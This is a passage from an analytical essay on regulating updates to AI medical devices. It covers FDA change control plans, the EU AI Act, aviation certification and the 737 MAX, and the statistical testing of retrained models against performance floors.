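The AI Act won't require the agency to go further. The Act mostly leaves aviation, like some other sectors, to its own laws. The Digital Omnibus only requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and those requirements don't include the exemption in Article 43(4).

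#### Why engineers can't trace a trained model line by line

Aviation is cautious for a technical reason. Engineers who write conventional aircraft software start with written requirements and must be able to link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If somebody edits forty lines, an engineer can therefore look up which requirements those lines serve, find what else depends on them, and repeat the relevant tests.

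A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be millions of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that people can't interpret these numbers, so nobody can identify which weights implement a given requirement. Retraining may change nearly all the weights while the surrounding code stays the same. Even with a complete and accurate list of the changes, a reviewer could tell almost nothing about which images the new version interprets differently.

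A standard check on testing also fails for neural networks. In ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, and treat any section that no test has reached as a warning. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage.

According to the FDA's guidance, a change is less likely to have side effects if the software consists of well-separated modules, but a trained model is rarely divided this way.

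EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", which means controlling and documenting the learning process instead of the lines of code. The applicant has to show where the data came from and that they suit the conditions of use, record how training produced each version, test the model on independent data, and quantify how well it should perform on inputs it hasn't seen. Quantifying this is hard, and research into practical methods continues. All this evidence is for one set of weights, so much of it has to be produced again after retraining.

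### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even with conventional software, a review can miss an important change. The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During development, the company extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further for the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

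MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities that the FAA convened, reported in 2019 that the certification documents had not kept up with the changes to MCAS. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the revised design, while key certification engineers said they had not. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unintended activation in a simulator, but had not simulated the failed sensor or the several alarms that came with it.

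Boeing made this change before the aircraft was certified, so the failure wasn't due to a missing trigger for re-approval. The safety assessment described an earlier design, and not everyone who relied on it knew that. MCAS also wasn't a learning system. The change was a fourfold increase in one number that any engineer could read, much like the wider limit in the FDA's surgical-robot example, yet people whose job was to look for such changes still missed it. Retraining changes far more numbers, and none of them has a plain meaning.

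The international panel recommended that reviewers judge each change by its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. A developer of medical software could do the same by testing a new version with the clinicians and other software that will use its output.

### One retrained model under each test

Suppose version 1 of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans finds 90% of bleeds. The developer trains it on another year of scans, without changing the code or the intended use. Version 2 finds 92%, but does slightly worse than version 1 on images from one old type of scanner.

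In the United States, the developer would probably need a new 510(k). A missed bleed can kill, and retraining has introduced a new cause of misses on the old scanner. The change also affects how well the program performs its main function, detecting bleeds. The FDA's nearest example is an improved algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care, which needs a new clearance for that reason. None of the agency's examples involves retraining, so this conclusion is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The developer could avoid the submission if the FDA had already authorised a predetermined change control plan that covered the update.

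The case is harder if drift has lowered version 1's score to 86% and retraining brings it back to 90%. Any argument by the developer that it has only restored the cleared specification looks weak. The FDA's examples of restoration are mostly fixes for bugs that kept the code from doing what its specification required, and version 2 may miss different patients even with the same score.

Under the AI Act, once it applies, whether version 2 needs a new assessment would depend on what the first one covered. If it covered retraining on new scans and version 2 stays within the limits it set, there is no substantial modification. If nobody planned for retraining, the developer has to work out whether the change affects compliance. Schnurr says retraining may do so if it alters accuracy for particular subgroups, and the loss of accuracy on the old scanner is similar. Two companies could therefore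 make the same change to the same weights, and only one of them would need a new assessment.

For an aviation example, suppose that the same kind of model finds runways in camera images and advises the pilot. In its first approvals, the FAA assumes that nobody will replace version 1 in service. To install version 2, the developer would presumably have to present it as a separate learned model, with new evidence about its data, training and performance. EASA expects an impact analysis even when only the computer that runs the model changes, so it would probably require at least that much for new weights. EASA's early policy would have ruled out even version 1 if an error by the model could cause a crash.

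### Small changes that add up

A developer could split one large change into ten small ones, each too minor to trigger a review. To prevent this, the FDA requires the manufacturer to compare every new version with the most recently cleared one, not with the version before, and to submit the device for review once the cumulative effect of the changes is significant. The submission should also describe any earlier unsubmitted changes that affect something a first application would have covered.

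This is a good rule, but it depends on the manufacturer to apply it honestly and measure well. The FDA may not know that versions 2 to 5 exist until an inspection or the next submission. A small loss in performance is also hard to distinguish from chance on a test set of ordinary size. A later section covers how such losses accumulate. Each new clearance also moves the baseline. If the FDA clears version 6, the manufacturer compares version 7 with version 6 instead of version 1.

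The AI Act is less explicit about cumulative changes. It uses the initial conformity assessment as its reference point, which suggests that providers should add up all changes since then, but its definition refers to "a change" and has no rule for combining several.

### Nothing to review

None of these tests covers drift, because each begins with a change to the product. When drift occurs, the manufacturer has no modification to enter in the flowchart or classify.

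Schnurr describes a version of this problem in which someone changes a different product. A hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another company's program to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second program sets its alarms according to the first one's score, with looser thresholds for patients at low risk. The maker of the first program then retrains it on newer patients, under a plan its assessors have approved, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well. The update probably isn't a substantial modification of the first program, and the maker of the second has changed nothing.

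## Approving planned changes in advance: the FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer that retrains its brain-scan program every year would probably need a new 510(k) clearance every year. It can avoid this by asking the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan lists future changes and how the manufacturer will make and test each one. The manufacturer can then release any update that fits the plan without another submission. Plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a submission, because a manufacturer can already make smaller ones by recording them in its own files.

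The FDA therefore examines the method for producing and testing new versions instead of examining each version before it reaches patients. This review may take place years before the manufacturer has collected the data.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA first described these plans in its 2019 discussion paper. Congress put them into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that would normally need a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, needs neither if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, require labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

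Section 515C also covers devices without AI. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list from the agency's device centre, includes final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general. The guidance for AI devices came first, with a draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final version was close to the draft, and the most noteworthy difference was that its title covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. Healthcare Dive also noted a new section on version control.

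The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA Group (2025), a private company, reported in *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. In the December 2024 text, the FDA had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's 2023 executive order and had endorsed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so it probably removed those passages.

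The main elements seem to remain in place. Knobbe Martens lists the same three components as before, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the 2024 version.

### Writing the plan

Suppose the developer of the brain-scan program expects, over the next few years, to retrain the model annually on new scans and to make the program work with new models of scanner. Its change control plan needs a Description of Modifications, a Modification Protocol and an Impact Assessment.

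#### The Description of Modifications

The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to test. An entry such as "Improve the model using new data" would not help a reviewer because almost any update would fit it. "Retrain the existing network on further adult head scans from the supported scanners, to find more bleeds without more false alarms" is much better. A reviewer could check the wording by asking whether it clearly includes or excludes a borderline update, such as adding children's scans to the training data. Schnurr's worry about providers who define the scope too broadly applies here too.

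For each change, the manufacturer explains why it is needed, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic or manual and global or local. If the change is local, the manufacturer describes the conditions that justify making it local.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software can change. For the brain-scan program, an annual update that a person approves would probably be easier to justify.

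A device changed under a plan must keep its intended use, and in general it should keep its indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients it is for. The FDA thinks most changes to the indications would be too hard to assess in advance. It is more open to retraining for better performance, adding new sources of the same kind of input, and tuning for a group of patients within the original population.

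The FDA illustrates the limits of a change control plan with software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary care staff. The plan allows the manufacturer to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two new smartphones without a new submission because they meet the specification and the software performs as well on them as before. Adding a heat-sensing camera requires a submission because the plan doesn't cover that technology. A version for patients to use themselves also requires one because it creates risks that the plan doesn't address.

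#### The Modification Protocol

The Modification Protocol describes how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and recommends a table showing which methods apply to which change. One method can apply to several changes. For example, the brain-scan developer might collect scans in the same way for both of its planned changes but test each change differently.

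The data management part covers where new scans will come from, which patients they will represent, and how the manufacturer will establish the right answer for each scan. If doctors decide which scans show a bleed, the FDA asks how many doctors there are, what qualifications they have, what information they see, and how they settle disagreements. The manufacturer should keep the test scans away from the people developing the model, and most of the test scans should come from hospitals that supplied no training data. The FDA also asks what will stop developers from gradually learning about the test set if they use it more than once.

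For retraining, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger the work, such as a date, a certain quantity of new data, or signs of drift. A tight limit on what may change can make the plan easier to review, but it can also make the update less useful. The FDA researchers' X-ray simulation showed that a model may fail to keep up with drift if only the last layer of the network is retrained.

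The performance evaluation part contains the acceptance criteria, which are thresholds an update must meet before release. The manufacturer must set these thresholds and choose its measures and statistical tests in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original should catch small losses in performance that add up over successive updates.

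The manufacturer also has to test whether an update has harmed anything it wasn't meant to change. With a plan, the manufacturer might not need a new submission to release the retrained program that did slightly worse on one old type of scanner. That would depend on whether the plan set a separate criterion for that scanner. The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk patient groups and imaging methods they need to evaluate, but lets them propose the thresholds. A reviewer who doesn't ask about the old scanner when reviewing the plan may not get another chance to raise it.

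If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the result and not release the update. The FDA allows a retest if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted batch of test files might be one such cause. Since the manufacturer carries out the investigation, it makes sense for a reviewer to ask beforehand which kinds of causes would justify a retest.

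Finally, the update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, how it will monitor performance and, where relevant, how it will go back to an earlier version. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell patients or doctors about any clinically important differences. This question is harder than it looks, because a better version of the brain-scan program might find a bleed in someone the hospital has already sent home.

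#### The Impact Assessment

In the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the device after each change with the unchanged device, explains how the planned tests address the risks, and considers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect.

The two changes planned for the brain-scan program could easily interact. Once the program supports a new scanner, images from that scanner will enter the next year's training data, and the retrained model may get worse at reading images from older machines. An assessment of each change on its own would miss this effect.

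#### What the reviewer decides

The FDA can authorise a plan only as part of authorising a device. This also applies when a manufacturer wants to add a plan to a device already on sale. The FDA must find that the device meets the usual standard with every change listed in the plan taken into account. Manufacturers can ask for feedback on a draft plan before they apply, and the FDA expects to ask for revisions during the review. If problems with the plan remain, the FDA may authorise the device on condition that the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

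### From a proposed change to a release

When the manufacturer later has a new version ready, the first question in the FDA's flowchart is whether the update is consistent with the authorised plan. It is consistent only if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer has followed the protocol in making it. If the update is consistent, the manufacturer records the change and its analysis and releases the update.

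The faster laboratory analyser needed a new clearance under the ordinary rules. In one of the FDA's example plans, however, an imaging system that highlights possible cancers becomes 20% faster without a new submission, because the plan already specified how accurate it must remain.

If the plan doesn't list a change, the manufacturer applies the general test for whether the change needs a new submission. A minor change may still need only a note in the manufacturer's files. The manufacturer should also check whether the unlisted change affects the risk controls the plan relies on.

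If a manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan but departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, since plans contain only changes significant enough to need one. The FDA gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. This applies however well the new version performs, which makes sense because scores measured against different standards may not be comparable.

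In a new submission, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise the modified device, a modified plan, or both. The FDA expects nearly all changes to a plan to need its review. Without that review, a manufacturer whose update missed the plan's threshold could lower it and try again.

Although the FDA's guidance is not binding, a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. Deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and selling such a device across state lines is unlawful. The FDA can respond by seizing devices or seeking an injunction.

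The FDA gives failure to meet the performance criteria as an example of a deviation, although it also expects manufacturers to record failures and hold back the update. The sensible reading is that a manufacturer may fail a test without penalty but may not ship the version that failed. A manufacturer also does not deviate by never using its plan, or by filing an ordinary submission for a change the plan covers.

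### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

The FDA's first worked example is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires the retrained software to have a significantly lower false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects, may fall below the original device's by no more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

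The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, but suppose the original detects 95% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. The new version raises a third fewer false alarms and detects 94.5% of episodes, and the test is large enough to rule out a true loss of more than two points. The manufacturer can then update the labelling, inform users, file its records and release the new version without a submission to the FDA.

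In this invented case, the FDA has allowed the software to become slightly worse at detecting emergencies. That may be a good trade for fewer false alarms, since staff who hear them constantly can start to ignore them. But accepting the margin is a judgement about patients' safety, even if a reviewer sees it as a technical detail, and the FDA made it before anyone knew how many false alarms the new version would prevent.

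In the second version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model again and finds that its sensitivity and false-alarm rate match the previous model's. It also finds that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the indications for use. That change needs a new submission, because the plan didn't include the claim or any method for testing predictions. Doctors may also need to respond differently to a warning about the next hour than to an alarm about a patient who is unstable now.

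The example leaves unclear whether the manufacturer could release the same model without the new claim. The plan requires fewer false alarms than the original device produced. If the previous version was the original, the retrained model hasn't reduced false alarms and fails the requirement. If an earlier update had already reduced them, the retrained model might pass. The hospital would then have software that could sound an alarm before the patient became unstable, and the labelling wouldn't explain why. The manufacturer would be wise to talk to the FDA first, as the agency encourages in doubtful cases.

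This rule applies even when a change improves the device's performance. Another of the FDA's examples is software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder in adults and children. After retraining the software, the manufacturer wants to advertise that it performs better in some of the children for whom it is already indicated. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan did not mention that claim.

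### Why a 510(k) comparison goes back to the original device

A plan complicates the 510(k) route because the "predicate", the existing device to which an applicant compares its own, may keep changing. Suppose the brain-scan program is the predicate and its developer now sells version 5, after four updates under its plan. Under section 515C, a rival must compare its product with version 1, the version the FDA cleared before those updates.

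This is probably because the FDA has reviewed evidence of how version 1 performs, but only a plan for producing the later versions. If rivals could compare their devices with version 5, they could get clearance by matching a product that no official had examined. That would make the long chains of equivalence behind some AI devices even less reliable.

The rule also means that improving a device doesn't raise the standard for its competitors. If version 1 finds 90% of bleeds and version 5, now on sale, finds 94%, a rival that finds 90% can still claim equivalence.

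Versions made under a plan can still enter the chain of predicates later. If the developer obtains a new 510(k) for version 6, perhaps to add a function the plan doesn't cover, version 6 can serve as a predicate with all the earlier updates included. The developer has to summarise those updates, and the FDA needs to understand how the device now performs, but the agency doesn't intend to re-examine whether the changes made under the plan were adequate. The protection therefore depends on how carefully reviewers look at version 6's performance.

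### Which kind of rule is a plan?

A plan combines all three kinds of rule, and the manufacturer drafts many of the terms itself.

| Part of the arrangement | Example for the brain-scan program | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Device identification | A new unique identifier for each new version | Prescriptive |
| Data and retraining methods | Three specialists read every test scan | Prescriptive once the FDA has authorised the plan |
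| Acceptance criteria | Finds at least 90% of bleeds, with no more false alarms than version 1 | Performance-based |
| Impact Assessment | The developer examines how new scanners affect retraining | Management-based |
| Monitoring and investigation of failures | The developer tracks performance and looks for the cause of a failed test | Management-based |

The methods are the unusual part of the plan, because the firm proposes them, the FDA reviews them, and the firm must then follow them. This avoids Coglianese's objection that regulators know too little to prescribe methods, since people who understand the product write the prescriptive rule for it. The rule still has the usual weakness of prescription. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer can't simply adopt a better way of labelling data if one comes along.

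Approving plans before use, as Canada did for fish processors, takes money and staff, so the FDA will need enough expert reviewers. A ProPublica analysis, reported by the FDA Group in September 2025, found that the agency's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff since the start of the Trump administration. Plans could save reviewers time by preventing repeat submissions, but most of that saving comes after the work of reviewing the plan.

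The management-based part relies on the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures by which it controls design, production and changes. The FDA's power to require a good quality system depends on the device's route to market. For a high-risk device with premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the manufacturer's methods or facilities break the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance for breaking those rules only if there is a substantial likelihood that the violation will potentially present a serious risk to health. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so the FDA has only this weaker power over most manufacturers that might use a plan.

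### Few AI devices have a plan

Most manufacturers of AI devices haven't used the option. For *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they found 794 devices, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The earliest of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023.

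*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, covers FDA records up to April 2026. It counts 170 devices with plans across all medical specialties, which suggests that most plans belong to devices without AI. In radiology, however, 34 of the 37 devices with plans use AI. Those 34 are about 4% of the 870 radiology AI devices the preprint lists, but the 870 include devices cleared before section 515C existed. Use is growing, as the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025.

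#### What the public can see

Dabek and colleagues also checked whether the public information about each plan included a list of modifications, a modification protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans.

| Element | Share of plans for which it was reported |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Notification plan | 74% |
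| Impact assessment | 72% |

These figures measure public reporting, so a missing element may still exist in the confidential plan. For example, the FDA is very unlikely to have authorised a plan with no list of modifications. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can't see the confidential plan.

For 70% of the devices with a notification plan, manufacturers would tell users about updates by changing the labelling or instructions. They would use a message in the software itself for 33% and contact users directly for 30%. For just over half, they would use at least two methods. A radiologist who has used a program for a year may have no reason to reread its instructions, so a manufacturer that relies on the labelling alone may not reach the users an update affects.

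The radiology preprint is less encouraging. It scored the public documents for each of the 34 devices against eight items from the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8 with an average of 5. For nine devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed about the plan, and the difference had to be resolved by hand. None of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

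The FDA's recommendations may explain that last gap. The agency asks manufacturers about monitoring and retraining triggers in the plan itself, but for the public documents it recommends a summary of the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. A manufacturer could follow that list exactly without mentioning drift. The preprint recommends that the FDA make standardised reporting of such controls a condition of authorisation. That would help hospitals, which are often the first to see a program's performance fall.

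#### Why so few?

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that some barriers remain unidentified. They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main barrier.

Timing must explain part of it. The final guidance appeared only in December 2024, two-thirds of the way through the study period, and manufacturers usually prepare submissions well in advance. The jump in radiology plans in 2025 fits this explanation. The 5.4% figure also includes every AI device, and a manufacturer that does not intend to retrain its model has no use for a plan.

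The rest is more speculative. A plan costs money upfront because the manufacturer has to design tests for updates it may never make. It also covers only limited changes, and those that would attract new customers, such as detecting another disease, usually need a submission anyway. In one FDA example, the manufacturer of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs. The new function needs its own clearance even though it is just as accurate.

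Manufacturers can also withdraw a plan during review, and a company waiting to start selling its device has a strong reason to drop a disputed plan and launch without it. Counts of authorised plans leave out any dropped this way, so more manufacturers may have sought authorisation for a plan than received it.

Some manufacturers would have preferred no review at all, but the FDA recently refused a petition to drop the 510(k) requirement for software that helps radiologists detect disease. According to the radiology preprint, the refusal confirms that the agency prefers to manage later changes through plans. If so, more companies may decide that a plan is worth the initial cost.

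### GE HealthCare's "self-updating" software

In August 2026, a claim that GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 updates itself drew attention to the product's change control plan. The software outlines tumours and healthy organs on scans before radiotherapy. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported that the FDA's clearance included new models for the brain and pelvis, and a plan that let the company deploy future updates "automatically" without new 510(k) applications.

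Any authorised plan lets a developer make the changes it covers without a new application. That doesn't mean the software retrains itself or installs new versions without a human decision, and the article offers no evidence that it does either. The article also warns that hospitals will have to rely on the developer's internal validation. This suggests that the company tests each new model before releasing it, in which case the software is locked between releases, like most other medical AI. "Self-updating" is therefore a poor description unless GE's plan specifically includes automatic changes.

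The difference matters to a hospital because nobody can stop a bad update before it reaches a patient unless GE's staff approve each release. The hospital should ask whether they do, whether it can refuse an update, and whether the version number will appear beside each outline. The FDA's questions for manufacturers cover all three points.

### Similar plans in other countries

Japan put a similar scheme into law before the United States did. Under an amendment to its device law that took effect in 2020, a manufacturer can ask the authorities to confirm a plan for future changes. It then notifies them before making each planned change, instead of seeking a new approval. An American manufacturer only has to document the change in its own records, so Japan's regulator should have a better idea of which version of a device is on sale.

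Britain's device regulator began by joining the FDA and Health Canada in October 2023 to publish five principles for change control plans that cover machine learning. One is that a plan should be "focused and bounded", which is close to the FDA's preference for a short list of specific changes. The principles don't exempt manufacturers from any legal duty, whereas the EU's AI Act will exempt planned changes from reassessment.

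Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports that a panel at a 2025 conference of food and drug lawyers described growing adoption of these plans around the world. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has since tried to align the national versions. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the forum has finalised a document with principles for regulators writing their own rules and a list of elements for manufacturers' plans. The document covers only software, as Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes, whereas section 515C allows plans for any device that needs premarket approval or a 510(k).

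## Testing each update before release

A criterion such as "finds at least 88% of bleeds" has to be checked on a sample of patients, and a lucky sample can make a bad version look acceptable. Whether the criterion comes from a change control plan or another rule, somebody has to turn it into a statistical test and decide how often that test may give the wrong answer.

### From a floor to a sample size

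Suppose version 1 of the brain-scan program has a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning it finds 90% of bleeds, and the regulator will accept nothing below 0.88. The difference of 0.02 is the non-inferiority margin. The regulator wants a version with a sensitivity of exactly 0.88 to pass no more than 2.5% of the time. The developer wants a version whose sensitivity is still 0.90 to pass at least 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power.

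Only scans with a confirmed bleed count towards sensitivity. With *n* of them, the measured score scatters around the true value with a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / *n*), which is 0.3/√*n*. If the scatter follows a bell curve (the "normal approximation"), the sample size follows in four steps:

1. The pass mark must be 1.96 standard errors above 0.88, because only 2.5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
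2. The pass mark must also be 0.84 standard errors below 0.90, because 80% of the curve lies above that point.
3. The gap of 0.02 therefore has to hold 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so one standard error can be at most 0.02/2.80, or about 0.00714.
4. Setting 0.3/√*n* equal to 0.00714 gives √*n* = 42, so *n* = 1,764.

If one patient in ten has a bleed, the developer needs scans from about 17,640 patients. The pass mark is 0.894, so a version that scores 0.89 in the test fails, even though that score is above the floor.

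The approximation slightly understates the sample needed. Measured sensitivity varies a little more when the true value is 0.88 than when it is 0.90, so a version at the floor would actually pass about 3.5% of the time. Correcting for this raises the number of bleeds to about 1,975. The choice of margin matters far more. Raising the floor to 0.89 would halve the margin and quadruple the sample to 7,056 bleeds. Real improvements need far fewer, and a version with a true sensitivity of 0.92 needs only about 360 bleeds to clear the 0.88 floor with the same power. Updates meant to leave performance unchanged, such as adding support for a new scanner, need much larger samples.

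A developer can save work by collecting known bleeds instead of scanning 17,640 consecutive patients, but the bleeds that hospitals have on file may be the easier ones to spot.

The calculation also treats version 1's sensitivity as known. If the developer has to measure both versions on separate scans, each version needs 3,528 bleeds. Running both on the same scans is better, because then only the bleeds on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 6% of bleeds, a total of about 1,176 bleeds is enough.

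#### Finding no harm is a different test

Releasing an update unless a test shows that it is worse is a poor safeguard, though a developer with too few bleeds may be tempted by this easier standard. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update whose performance fell by slightly more than the permitted margin in one of 32 subgroups, with 512 test examples in each. The "no detected harm" rule allowed its release in 99.7% of 20,000 trials. A non-inferiority test, which requires the developer to show that the loss is within the margin, allowed it in 2.6%.

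If an update can be released unless a test detects harm, a poor test makes approval more likely, because harm is harder to detect in a smaller sample. Reviewers should check whether a test protocol requires evidence that the update is no worse than the current version, or only a lack of evidence that it is worse, since "we found no significant difference" can be reported in both cases.

### Small losses that add up

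Performance can decline even under a proper test if the developer compares each version only with its predecessor. With a margin of 0.02, version 2 may have a sensitivity of 0.88 and version 3 a sensitivity of 0.86. After ten updates, the program may detect only 70% of bleeds even though every update passed the test.

A fall that steep is unlikely, because a version exactly at the limit passes only 2.5% of the time. Smaller losses are more likely to pass, and a larger test set makes them more likely still. With 7,056 bleeds in the test set, a version that had lost 0.01 would pass about four times in five, and ten such losses would bring the program down to 0.80.

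Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep", a term that comes from trials in which each new drug is shown to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, a developer repeatedly proposes new versions of a diagnostic model, and an automatic policy approves or rejects each one based on its sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), with a margin of 0.05 for both. They ran each simulation 50 times.

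In the first simulation, each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the two measures alternating. Each change seemed an acceptable trade-off, but together they made the model worse on both measures. Under a policy of comparing each proposal with the last approved version, average sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 over 200 rounds. Comparing each proposal with the original model kept it at 0.779.

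Comparing each update with a fixed reference is therefore the obvious remedy, but it can allow updates that perform worse than the version they replace. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The original model had a sensitivity of 0.697, so later versions could lose most of what they had gained and still beat it. The policy with the fixed reference ended at a sensitivity of 0.749, while the one that used the last approved version ended at 0.801. This result supports the FDA's advice to compare each update with both the original model and the last approved version.

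Feng and colleagues propose a stricter policy that compares each proposal with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any run of fifteen rounds. This did well in both simulations, ending at 0.778 and 0.799. It did less well when most of the proposals were good. In a third simulation, where the developer retrained the model on accumulating data, approving everything untested gave an average sensitivity of 0.922 over the whole run, against 0.825 for the strict policy. The two were almost level by the end, but until then patients would have had a worse model under the strict policy.

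The third simulation means that a regulator who demands very strong proof should also count the delay as a harm. I would not read it as a case for skipping the tests, because nobody knows beforehand which kind of developer they are dealing with.

The guarantees also depend on the patients staying much the same. In a simulation where population shifts kept changing which model was better, the strict policy finished with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the original. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that can handle such shifts. Drift also makes the fixed reference less reliable. If version 1 now finds only 86% of bleeds, a new version within 0.02 of it may find 84%, so the plan also needs the absolute floor of 0.88.

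No automatic policy in the 2019 study could limit errors forever without giving up a lot of improvement. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years and let the policy run in between. This is similar to Vokinger and colleagues' proposal that authorisations should expire.

### Many tests, one lucky pass

Testing more versions raises the chance that an unacceptable one passes, even if each is compared with the same fixed floor. A version exactly at the floor has a 2.5% chance of passing. If a developer submits twenty such versions and tests each on new patients, the chance that all of them fail is 0.975^20, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one unacceptable version passes is about 40%.

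This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that keeps adjusting a disappointing model and resubmitting it also gets repeated chances to pass by luck. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a developer searched 100 harmful candidates for one that passed and released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials.

The usual remedy is an error budget. The regulator sets the total acceptable chance of ever approving a bad version, say 2.5%, and the developer divides it among the tests. With twenty tests, an equal split gives each one 0.125%, which raises the number of bleeds needed per test from 1,764 to about 3,360. With a correction of this kind, the search through 100 candidates released a harmful model in only 3.0% of trials.

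Equal shares work only if someone knows how many updates there will be. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use shares that shrink fast enough to cover an unlimited number. Update *r* gets 6/(π²*r*²) of the budget, and these fractions add up to exactly one however long the series runs. Applied to the brain-scan program with a total budget of 2.5%, the schedule looks like this:

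| Update | Share of the 2.5% budget | Chance that a version at the floor passes | Confirmed bleeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 1.5% | about 2,030 |
| 2nd | 15% | 0.38% | about 2,770 |
| 10th | 0.6% | 0.015% | about 4,460 |
| 100th | 0.006% | 0.00015% | about 6,830 |

The requirement grows slowly, but a developer still has to find thousands of new bleeds for every update. Sun and colleagues avoid this because they can simulate their test data. They studied AI agents that analyse experiments, including one that decides whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream like the original. A computer can simulate any number of trials in which the generic does not match the original and count how often the agent wrongly classes it as a match. A language model proposed ten rounds of updates to each agent. Without any checks, the false positive rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3%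 for one that judged changes to a shopping app. With the budget, both rates stayed below the 5% target, and the two agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates offered.

That guarantee covers only the situations in the simulation. Simulating a drug trial is fairly easy, but simulated brain scans would have to reproduce every unusual way a real bleed can look. A regulator would also have to approve the simulator.

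### When updates learn the test

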